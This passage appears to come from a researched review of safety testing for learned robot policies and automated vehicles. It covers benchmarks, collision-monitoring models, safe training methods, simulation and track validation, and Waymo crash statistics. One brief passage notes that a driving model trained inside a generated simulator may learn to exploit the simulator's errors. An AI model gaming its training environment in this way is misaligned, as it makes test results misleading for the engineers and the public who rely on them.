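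Across four policies, 71% of successful runs were unsafe. The robots broke the safety condition in 92% of runs where they had to deal with a hazard first, 68% of runs with a hazard on the way, and 52% of runs that tested the final state. Human reviewers who watched 240 of the runs mostly agreed with the software's verdicts. Because the researchers designed every task around a trap, these percentages don't apply to ordinary household work.

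Telling the robot to be careful hardly helped. The policies completed 9.8% of runs safely with the plain instruction and 10.1% with an added general request to avoid hazards. When the instruction described the exact hazard and the precaution to take, safe completions fell to 5.9%, and the policies completed fewer tasks overall and broke more limits on the way to the goal. An operator therefore can't rely on a written warning to keep such a robot safe. Long warnings may be too unlike the short instructions in the policies' training data.

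### Simulated people and hands

None of the results so far involve people. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, added simulated ones. Their benchmark has five suites of tasks, each with three difficulty levels and five tasks per level:

- In the grasping suite, the robot must hold objects by a safe part. The objects start in standard positions, then in shifted ones, and finally at unfamiliar angles.
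- In the human-interaction suite, the robot works with a simulated person. The harder levels move the person or reword the instruction.
- In the tabletop suite, the robot must avoid obstacles that stand still, move, or have unfamiliar shapes.
- In the hand-avoidance suite, the robot must reach past a human hand holding an object. The hand is still at the first level and moving at the second, and at the third it has an unfamiliar pose and object.
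- In the reasoning suite, a model sees a picture and an instruction and must refuse if the request is dangerous.

The hands come from a computer model of human anatomy combined with software that generates realistic grips. The rules forbid contact with certain objects and can cap the gripper's force. Any violation ends the run as a failure.

Before testing, the researchers fine-tuned eight policies on collision-free demonstrations from a set of 19,664. A motion planner had generated these from a few key positions chosen by people. The set covered only the first two levels of the four physical suites, so the third level tests the policies in unfamiliar situations. The table gives success rates for the two suites with people.

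| Policy | Interaction: standard | Interaction: person moved | Interaction: reworded | Hand: still | Hand: moving | Hand: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0% | 80.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 26.0% | 30.0% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| UniVLA | 46.7% | 44.0% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
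| VLA-JEPA | 81.3% | 83.3% | 59.3% | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 69.3% | 80.7% | 68.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7% | 85.3% | 73.3% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |

The best policy, π0.5, usually coped with a person beside it but failed about half the time when it had to reach past a hand. The second level was often easier than the first, even though the hand was moving. Each simulated hand follows a set line or circle, so in some runs the hand may have moved out of the robot's way.

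In runs with unfamiliar hands, π0.5 succeeded 51.3% of the time and collided 10.0% of the time, a collision rate that would be unacceptable near a real hand. In the rest, it failed without hitting anything, because it wavered, got stuck or ran out of time. A conventional motion planner given exact positions completed 87% of the runs with unfamiliar hands without a collision, so the collisions weren't inevitable.

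Learned policies seem to avoid collisions much better when their training demonstrations include obstacles. After fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of safety test runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0%. Increasing the number of avoidance examples from 50 to 500 per task cut OpenVLA-OFT's rate of collisions with unfamiliar hands from 20.0% to 11.7%, and π0.5's from 12.7% to 10.0%.

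Cui and colleagues tested two other models on dangerous instructions. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful requests but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% of the openly harmful requests and 36% of those with a subtle trap. Neither model was controlling a robot, so these figures measure only whether a model recognises the danger.

### Vision-language models as collision monitors

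If policies collide this often, another model could perhaps monitor the cameras and raise an alarm. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this idea with a benchmark called TouchSafeBench. It uses short clips, each showing three moments, of a simulated mobile robot sharing homes with a walking person. One task was to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. The other was to warn of a collision up to about a second ahead.

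The researchers scored each of the three answer types by F1, which combines the share of a model's alarms that were right with the share of real events it caught, and averaged the results. Random guessing would score about 33%. On recognising collisions, GPT-5.5 scored 56% at best, compared with 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. No model scored above 56% on early warning either. One human expert reached 74% on the same clips.

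On average across the tests, the models recognised only 39% of collisions with a person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. They also raised many false alarms. With colour cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77% of near misses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64%. The human expert, who had two extra camera views, did so in 22%. An overhead map of everyone's path cut the models' false alarms to between 6% and 34%, but made them worse at recognising contact.

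The human scored 74%, so the cameras are probably part of the problem. They often don't show the robot's whole body, and a light touch may leave no visible trace. Newer models may well get closer to the human score, but a better model can't recover information that the images don't contain. For now, a laser scanner that measures distance is a far better basis for a safety function. A vision-language model could still help notice hazards that a scanner can't identify, such as a knife in the gripper.

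### Real arms and real people

None of these five benchmarks tests an unfiltered policy on a real arm with a person nearby. Fan and colleagues' hardware test used packets and cans. Cui and colleagues ran π0 on a real arm that had to move a bowl past a fragile bottle. Without a filter, the arm knocked the bottle over. Wang and colleagues checked their findings on real recordings, but they tested monitors rather than policies that control a robot.

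The experiments with people beside real arms in the previous section all used a filter, which is a sensible precaution but means they don't show how often the policy alone would have hit someone. Simulated people are a poor substitute because they don't flinch, change their minds or reach for the same cup as the robot. Researchers could get closer to measuring this without putting anyone at risk by running policies against the force-measuring instruments that integrators already use. This would at least replace the 200-newton proxy with limits for particular body parts.

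### Training a policy to be safer

Developers can also build safety into the training. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, does this with constrained reinforcement learning. As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, explains, the policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping each kind of safety cost within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcⱼ,ₜ] ≤ dⱼ for every j

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, such as points for progress on the task, cⱼ,ₜ is the cost of a violation of type j at that step, such as a collision, and dⱼ is the budget for that type. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over runs.

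A common way to train under such a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The training program raises the penalty while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. According to *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), this often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Tayal and Nambi train an extra network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. While it can, the policy learns to do the task, but near the point where it no longer can, the policy learns only to get back to safety. Compared with SafeVLA, their method cut the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised task success by 13 percentage points.

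The extra network learns from scores that a vision-language model gives to images, so people don't have to label every step. But such models are unreliable at recognizing collisions, so the training may miss some of the violations it is meant to prevent. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes getting the safety signal from a video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The policy can then learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones, provided the predictions are right.

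Fan and colleagues used preference training, which needs no budget. They ran π0.5 1,600 times on ten tabletop tasks and paired safe successes with unsafe ones that began from the same position, which gave 607 pairs. Let Δ be the change, since training began, in the policy's error when it tries to reproduce a recorded run. For each pair, training minimises

log(1 + exp(β[Δ(safe) − Δ(unsafe)])) + λL(safe)

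where L(safe) is the error on the safe run and β and λ are constants. The first term falls as the policy becomes better at reproducing the safe run than the unsafe one. The second keeps it from forgetting how to do the task. The table gives results from 200 test runs per policy.

| Further training of π0.5 | Tasks completed | Runs within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitating its own successes, safe or not | 99.0% | 84.0% |
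| Imitating only its safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Preference training, first attempt | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Preference training, second attempt | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Preference training, third attempt | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Preference training, average | 98.7% | 90.8% |

Imitating safe runs made little difference, but comparing them with unsafe ones raised the safe share from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. Results ranged from 88.5% to 94.5% across three attempts that differed only in their random numbers. The method also can't teach a policy something it never does. For 32 of the 202 unsafe successes in the training runs, π0.5 had no safe success from the same position to learn from. Nearly all of the 202 involved nudging another object by more than 5 millimetres, so the improvement provides little evidence about injuries.

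Changes in test conditions can affect a policy's measured safety more than preference training does. On the same ten tasks, π0.5 without preference training stayed within the limits in 75.5% of runs in the main benchmark and 85.0% in this test. Only the starting positions and the time limit had changed, and the difference is larger than the average gain from preference training. A safety rate measured in one laboratory may therefore not hold in another.

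A low average can also hide rare, severe accidents. Suppose the budget allows an average of 1 newton of excess force per run. A policy that exceeds the force limit by 1 newton on every run stays within the budget, and so does one that exceeds it by 1,000 newtons once in a thousand runs. Hu and colleagues make a related argument for filters, that reinforcement learning usually trades safety against reward instead of treating it as a fixed limit.

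Passing every test run would prove little about rare events. If a policy broke no limits in 200 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which is almost one violation an hour for a robot doing 60 tasks an hour. Most violations would hurt nobody. But to show by testing alone that a policy endangers people as rarely as performance level d requires, a laboratory would need about 180 million runs with no dangerous violations.

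## Simulation and test-track evidence for automated vehicles

Like robot laboratories, developers of automated driving systems (ADSs) need a lot of testing to show that failures are rare. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, put the crash rate of drivers in Michigan at about one per 333,000 miles. An ADS would have to drive about a million miles without a crash before its developers could say with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than those drivers. To avoid driving that far with every new version of the software, developers test dangerous situations separately, mostly in simulation, and repeat a few of them with a real car on a closed track.

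### Where test scenarios come from

A scenario is a short traffic situation in which somebody does something dangerous, such as running a red light. Police records show which conflicts end in crashes but contain little about the seconds beforehand. Dashcams and studies of everyday driving provide some of that missing detail, and a company's own test cars record how people around them drive and walk.

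Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo combined these sources before opening its driverless-taxi service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Engineers began with the scenarios for an existing service in suburban Chandler, Arizona. They dropped those that couldn't occur in the new areas, such as conflicts at roundabouts, and searched driving logs for new situations. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers added cases in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. They also added a pedestrian who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

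Test staff acted out most of these scenarios on a closed track while a car recorded them with its sensors. Engineers can replay a recording through new software and change the other road users' positions or speeds to make a collision harder to avoid, without putting anyone in danger. A program simulates the sensor data for scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with light-rail trains.

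### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked car and stops in the lane. The main parameters are the speed v of the approaching car and its distance D from the person when they come into view. If the car reacts after a time τ and then brakes at a, it stops in time if

D ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

If D is shorter than the stopping distance but the car has started braking, the car hits the person at √(v² − 2a(D − vτ)). The table compares an ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds with a driver who reacts in 0.9 seconds. Both travel at 8 m/s (18 mph) and brake at 7 m/s². All these values are illustrative, including how often each distance occurs.

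| Distance when the person appears | Share of such events | ADS | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1% | hits at 6.4 m/s | hits at 8.0 m/s |
| 6 m | 4% | hits at 3.7 m/s | hits at 8.0 m/s |
| 8 m | 15% | stops | hits at 7.3 m/s |
| 10 m | 30% | stops | hits at 5.0 m/s |
| 12 m | 50% | stops | stops |

The ADS passes if it only has to do as well as the driver, but fails if it must never hit anyone. Liu and colleagues use a rule between these two. It excludes cases that require braking harder than 7.06 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, and fails the system if it collides in any other case. This rule would exclude the 4-metre case, which needs 8 m/s² even with an instant reaction, but the ADS would still fail because it collides in the 6-metre case.

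Weighting the cases also changes the result. If all five count equally, the ADS hits the person in 40% of them and the driver hits the person in 80%. If they are weighted by how often each distance occurs, the figures are 5% and 50%. To get a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often people step out. If someone stepped out once in 100,000 miles, this ADS would hit a person about once in two million miles.

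Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in a similar scenario without the parked car. A simulated pedestrian walking along the roadside suddenly crossed the road. The researchers varied the pedestrian's speed and distance to make 33 cases and ran each three times. The software collided in 79% of the runs. It had no collisions in 50 cases at a marked crosswalk, so a tester who had tried only crosswalks would have concluded that it handled pedestrians well. Overall, Autoware passed six of 14 such groups of cases.

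### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo's tests compare its ADS with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the conflict. NIEON's role is similar to that of the reference drivers in UN Regulation 157, but its reaction time isn't fixed. The model reacts faster to sudden events than to ones that develop slowly, based on a linear relationship that researchers fitted to data on human drivers. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to choose one maneuver.

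The test set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Engineers divided it into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the ADS had to match or beat the model on both the number of collisions and the number of crashes likely to cause serious injury. A crash counted as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated probability was at least 1.5% for crashes with children, 5% for crashes between vehicles, and 10% for crashes with other pedestrians and cyclists.

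Kusano and colleagues report that the ADS met the standard, but they don't give the number of collisions in each group. Waymo also chose how quickly its model driver reacts, with a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The result supports only the claim that the ADS handled other people's dangerous mistakes at least as well as this model did. It can't be converted into a crash rate because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur.

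Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, published actual counts for a much smaller set. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler and put either the Waymo ADS or the model in place of the driver who had to respond. Of 16 conflicts, the ADS prevented 12 and the model prevented 10. The ADS reduced serious-injury risk by 93% and the model reduced it by 84%.

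A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury results are a little more persuasive, because the ADS had the lower risk in all six conflicts that the model failed to prevent. But the company that makes the ADS ran these simulations, and each starts after the conflict has begun, so they don't show how often either driver would have got into a conflict.

### Driving slowly before anything happens

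In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who came out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. By Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both brake at 7 m/s², the gap in impact speed corresponds to the car reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human.

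But the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reported that the collision happened near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly. A human driving at 12 mph when the child appeared would have stopped in time with the same braking, even with the model's slower reaction. Waymo's comparison supports its claim about reactions but doesn't show whether 17 mph was a careful speed.

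Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The model predicts several ways the scene could develop and follows a plan that should avoid collisions while keeping to its lane and preferred speed. It assumes other drivers will obey the rules until one visibly doesn't, and it changes plans as evidence builds up that the current one is bad. The model also includes human limits, such as 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals.

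The team tuned the model by hand to match human behaviour in two conflicts, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced how people reacted in a third conflict, in which a car failed to give way at a junction. This is good evidence that it isn't just a fit to the first two situations. None of the conflicts involved a pedestrian, so the study doesn't show how a careful driver would approach a school. Outside researchers can test this themselves, because Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use.

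### Making rare crashes common

Engineers can estimate a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic and counting crashes, but this takes a long time if the ADS rarely crashes. Importance sampling takes less time because it makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated crash rate for that change.

Suppose drivers run a red light at one junction crossing in 10,000, and the ADS crashes in a fifth of those cases. Its true crash rate is then one in 50,000 crossings. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or five million simulated crossings. If the simulated drivers run the light at one crossing in ten instead, 100 crashes take only about 5,000 crossings. Because this makes red-light running 1,000 times too common, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 5,000, or one in 50,000, which matches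 the true rate.

In general, let p(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Let A(x) be 1 if the ADS crashes and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) Σ A(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average because the simulation produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator. This fails if q(x) is zero for some situation in which the ADS would crash, because the simulation never produces that crash. If q(x) is very small, a single crash can have a huge weight and dominate the result.

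*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes software that identifies the nearby vehicle posing the greatest danger at each moment and changes only that vehicle's behaviour, while the others keep driving normally. The approach builds on 2023 work by Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan. According to Mcity, the university's test facility, they trained the simulated traffic only on dangerous moments, discarding the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. Their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

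Liu and colleagues used the newer version to test Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban circuit. They estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The real rate could be higher, because they gave the software the exact positions of other road users, which ruled out perception errors. Autoware also wasn't a demanding test of the method, whose speed-up matters most for systems that rarely crash. Ordinary simulation would produce 100 Autoware crashes in about 33,000 miles, but it would need 33 million miles to produce as many for a car as safe as a human driver. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

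The correction also depends on p(x), which comes from a model of human traffic. If people run red lights ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of those crashes will be a tenth of the true rate. As a check, Liu and colleagues simulated traffic with only human drivers and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The types of crash were also similar. These results support the model of how people drive among other people, but they are weaker evidence that it captures how people respond to an ADS that hesitates in unexpected places.

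Other programs search for crashes, for example by adjusting speeds and positions until the ADS hits something. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation* (2026) reviews several such methods and warns that existing simulations can distort how people behave and how common each situation is. Searching for crashes is useful for finding faults, but it can't produce a crash rate by itself.

### Generated worlds for end-to-end systems

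Autoware has a separate planner, so testers can give the planner a list of objects instead of camera images. An end-to-end system may need images at every step, and those images must change when the car does something new, which recorded images don't do. If the car brakes earlier than the one that made the recording, the recorded traffic behind may drive into it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls such unrealistic crashes "ghost" collisions.

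Developers are now replacing recordings with video models, networks trained to generate the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's movement. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a test starts with a recording of the seconds before an event. The driving model then chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, the video model generates what the cameras would see, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed-loop test because the car's actions affect its later input. Generating the images takes a lot of computing. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports four frames a second for seven cameras, using two graphics processors. A car at 15 m/s travels almost 4 metres between those frames, so they are too far apart to test how it responds to a pedestrian who appears 6 metres ahead.

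A video model can also be adapted to choose a car's path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared its adapted model with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model about five times its size, in 20-second closed-loop tests across 574 scenes.

| Share of runs with a collision | Alpamayo 1.5 | OmniDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |

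Most of the improvement is in rear collisions. If another vehicle ran into the car from behind in most of these, some could be ghost collisions. The difference in front collisions is less than one scene. The rates also can't be close to real ones, since the better model would have had about 24 collisions in roughly three hours of driving. They are useful only for comparing models under the same conditions.

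A collision rate can mislead even when used for comparison. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) tested a driving model on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of dangerous situations, and found that the benchmark doesn't adequately check whether the car follows its intended route. A car could therefore do well by swerving away from everything. Similarly, *CausalDrive* reports far fewer ghost collisions than replayed recordings produce, but a simulator in which other drivers always give way would also have fewer collisions and be less realistic.

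Developers also train driving models inside these simulators. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that such training substantially reduced collisions, but the test was also simulated. A model trained this way may learn to exploit its simulator's errors, such as generated pedestrians that always stop at the kerb. Only road or track tests can rule this out. *X-World 1.6* reports that road testers noticed better driving after training, but gives no measurements.

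### Checking the simulator against the track

The most direct check is to run the same software through the same case in simulation and on a track, then compare the car's position at each moment and whether it hit anything. Small errors in the simulator matter most in borderline cases. Suppose the simulator in the parked-car example assumes braking of 7 m/s², but the real car brakes at only 6.5 m/s². If the person appears 10 metres ahead, the car stops in time either way. At 7 metres, the simulated car stops with 3 centimetres to spare, while the real one hits the person at about 2 m/s.

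Before each driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies and a safety driver on board. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning that it doesn't brake too early. It makes sense to guard against optimism, since a pessimistic simulator is safer. But the second condition allows the simulator to be optimistic in almost half the runs, and Kusano and colleagues don't say how large the errors were. The comparison also requires targets that a car can safely hit, so it probably covers few of the conflicts with other vehicles, which make up more than half the test set.

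Liu and colleagues tested two real cars on a track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all five cases in which a child dummy crossed its path, but with only five cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. They drove a Lincoln running Autoware around the empty track while a computer added virtual traffic. They describe the Lincoln's crashes as consistent with those in simulation but don't measure the difference.

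*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed 235 studies, 179 of which tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and concluded that narrowing it doesn't by itself make test results credible. For example, simulated rain may have the right intensity and still affect a camera network differently from real rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore recommends checking the perception software's response as well as the rain.

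Researchers without a track can compare simulators. *SimFusion* (2026) searched for failures partly in a simple, fast simulator and reran every failure found there in a more detailed one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) accepted a failure only if it also occurred in simulators that the search didn't use. These checks remove false alarms but miss the more dangerous error, a case that the first simulator wrongly passes, because nobody reruns it.

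### Scenarios that nobody listed

The main objection to all this testing is that nobody can list every scenario that matters. Waymo's own figures support this objection. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 collisions from their simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over on the road. The test set didn't cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway, an everyday manoeuvre, in a way the engineers hadn't included.

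One reply is that a test set needs to cover types of conflict, not every instance. Liu and colleagues chose conflicts whose crash types account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around their track. Waymo checks its list against national crash databases and adds conflicts its test cars find, and Kusano and colleagues argue that the set becomes representative over time. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from a single figure of 25%. A series of reviews in which the uncovered share kept falling would be better evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes a call for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains.

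Simulated traffic can also produce situations that no engineer wrote down. In Liu and colleagues' test, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another car edged in at a particular position relative to it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Still, random traffic can combine only the kinds of road users and behaviour that someone has built into the simulator, so an event nobody has added, such as a mattress falling off a van, won't occur.

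Gaps left by simulation and track testing can only show up on the road, so regulators also want companies to monitor their cars after release. The draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) covers both the credibility of simulations and the reporting of incidents in service. Monitoring can also look for warning signs before a crash happens. A European Commission document listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested possible signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fleet operator could use such a measure to notice, before anyone is hurt, that a software update makes cars follow too closely, but it would not give warning of a child about to run out from behind an SUV.

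## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Once driverless cars carry passengers, they encounter situations that no engineer thought to simulate. Analysts can divide their crashes by the miles they drive and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors publish little or none, so most of what outsiders know about driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

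### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at random, at a rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives m miles without one is e^(−rm). To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse than r, the fleet has to drive far enough without a fatal crash to bring this probability down to 5%:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Using the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. *Illinois traffic deaths drop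 20% in first half of 2026* (Fox 32 Chicago, 2026) reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time. A fleet with half their death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of their death rate would pass 74% of the time.

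The national rate also doesn't suit a city taxi, because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas a fleet operator counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. It covered four urban areas where Waymo operates and excluded freeways. The resulting rate is 2.2 drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which cuts the required distance to 136 million miles.

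By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over that distance. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one, in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after being hit by another car, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. One fatal crash raises the required distance from 136 to 215 million miles, and a second would raise it to 286 million. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. This is cautious, but the mileage is now nearly enough for a count of deaths to be informative.

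### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can show a difference in injury rates sooner. The table compares Waymo's crashes through June 2026 with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
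| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The ranges are based on the rounded counts and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark.

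A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo, reports an injury, regardless of fault. Waymo also requests the police report and counts the crash as serious if an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown", so the count of three serious crashes could still rise.

The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. This may be because a careful controller can avoid hitting the car in front but has less influence on the driver behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower,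 a difference that could be due to chance.

Waymo researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Scanlon and colleagues set out the human benchmarks in 2024. Kusano and colleagues then compared them with driverless crash rates in two papers, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. At 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The injury result has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

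### Building the human benchmark

Nobody records every mile and every crash of human drivers, so Waymo estimates their crash rate. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It then divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because an American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and a fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes.

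Next, Waymo adjusts for location. Crash rates vary within a city, so it weights each district by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Last, Waymo corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the injury rate by 0.68. It doesn't apply this correction to the serious-injury or airbag-deployment rates.

Each choice changes the result. The table starts from the published injury figures and changes one step at a time.

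| Comparison | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% lower |
| Crashes counted instead of vehicles | 2.09 | 0.67 | 68% lower |
| San Francisco without location weights | about 2.3 | 0.67 | about 71% lower |

The last row needs explaining. Teoh and colleagues calculated human injury rates for whole urban areas, without location weights or a correction for unreported crashes. Dividing their Phoenix and Los Angeles rates by 0.68 to correct for unreported crashes brings them within about 2% of Waymo's benchmarks. For San Francisco, the same correction gives 1.87 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Most of that gap probably comes from the location weights, since Waymo drives largely in the dense centre and the urban area includes quiet suburbs.

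Weighting the benchmark by location is right in principle, because a taxi fleet working downtown should be compared with human drivers on downtown streets. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers across all five areas, so an error in the city's adjustment would shift the overall figure. Without any adjustment there, the reduction would still be about 71%.

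The definition of a crash matters far more than any of these steps. Waymo's federal reports include scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle involved changed speed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases against the ADS.

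| What counts as a Waymo crash | Number in about 50 million miles | Rate per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Only crashes a person might report to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |

Depending on the comparison, the same cars on the same roads appear almost twice as dangerous as human drivers or about a third as dangerous. The first comparison is unfair because the human figure leaves out minor scrapes. The second depends on judgement, but the cars also do better on injury crashes, which take less judgement to compare. Their injury crash rate is 81% below the human rate, with a 95% range of 68% to 89%.

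### What American companies must report

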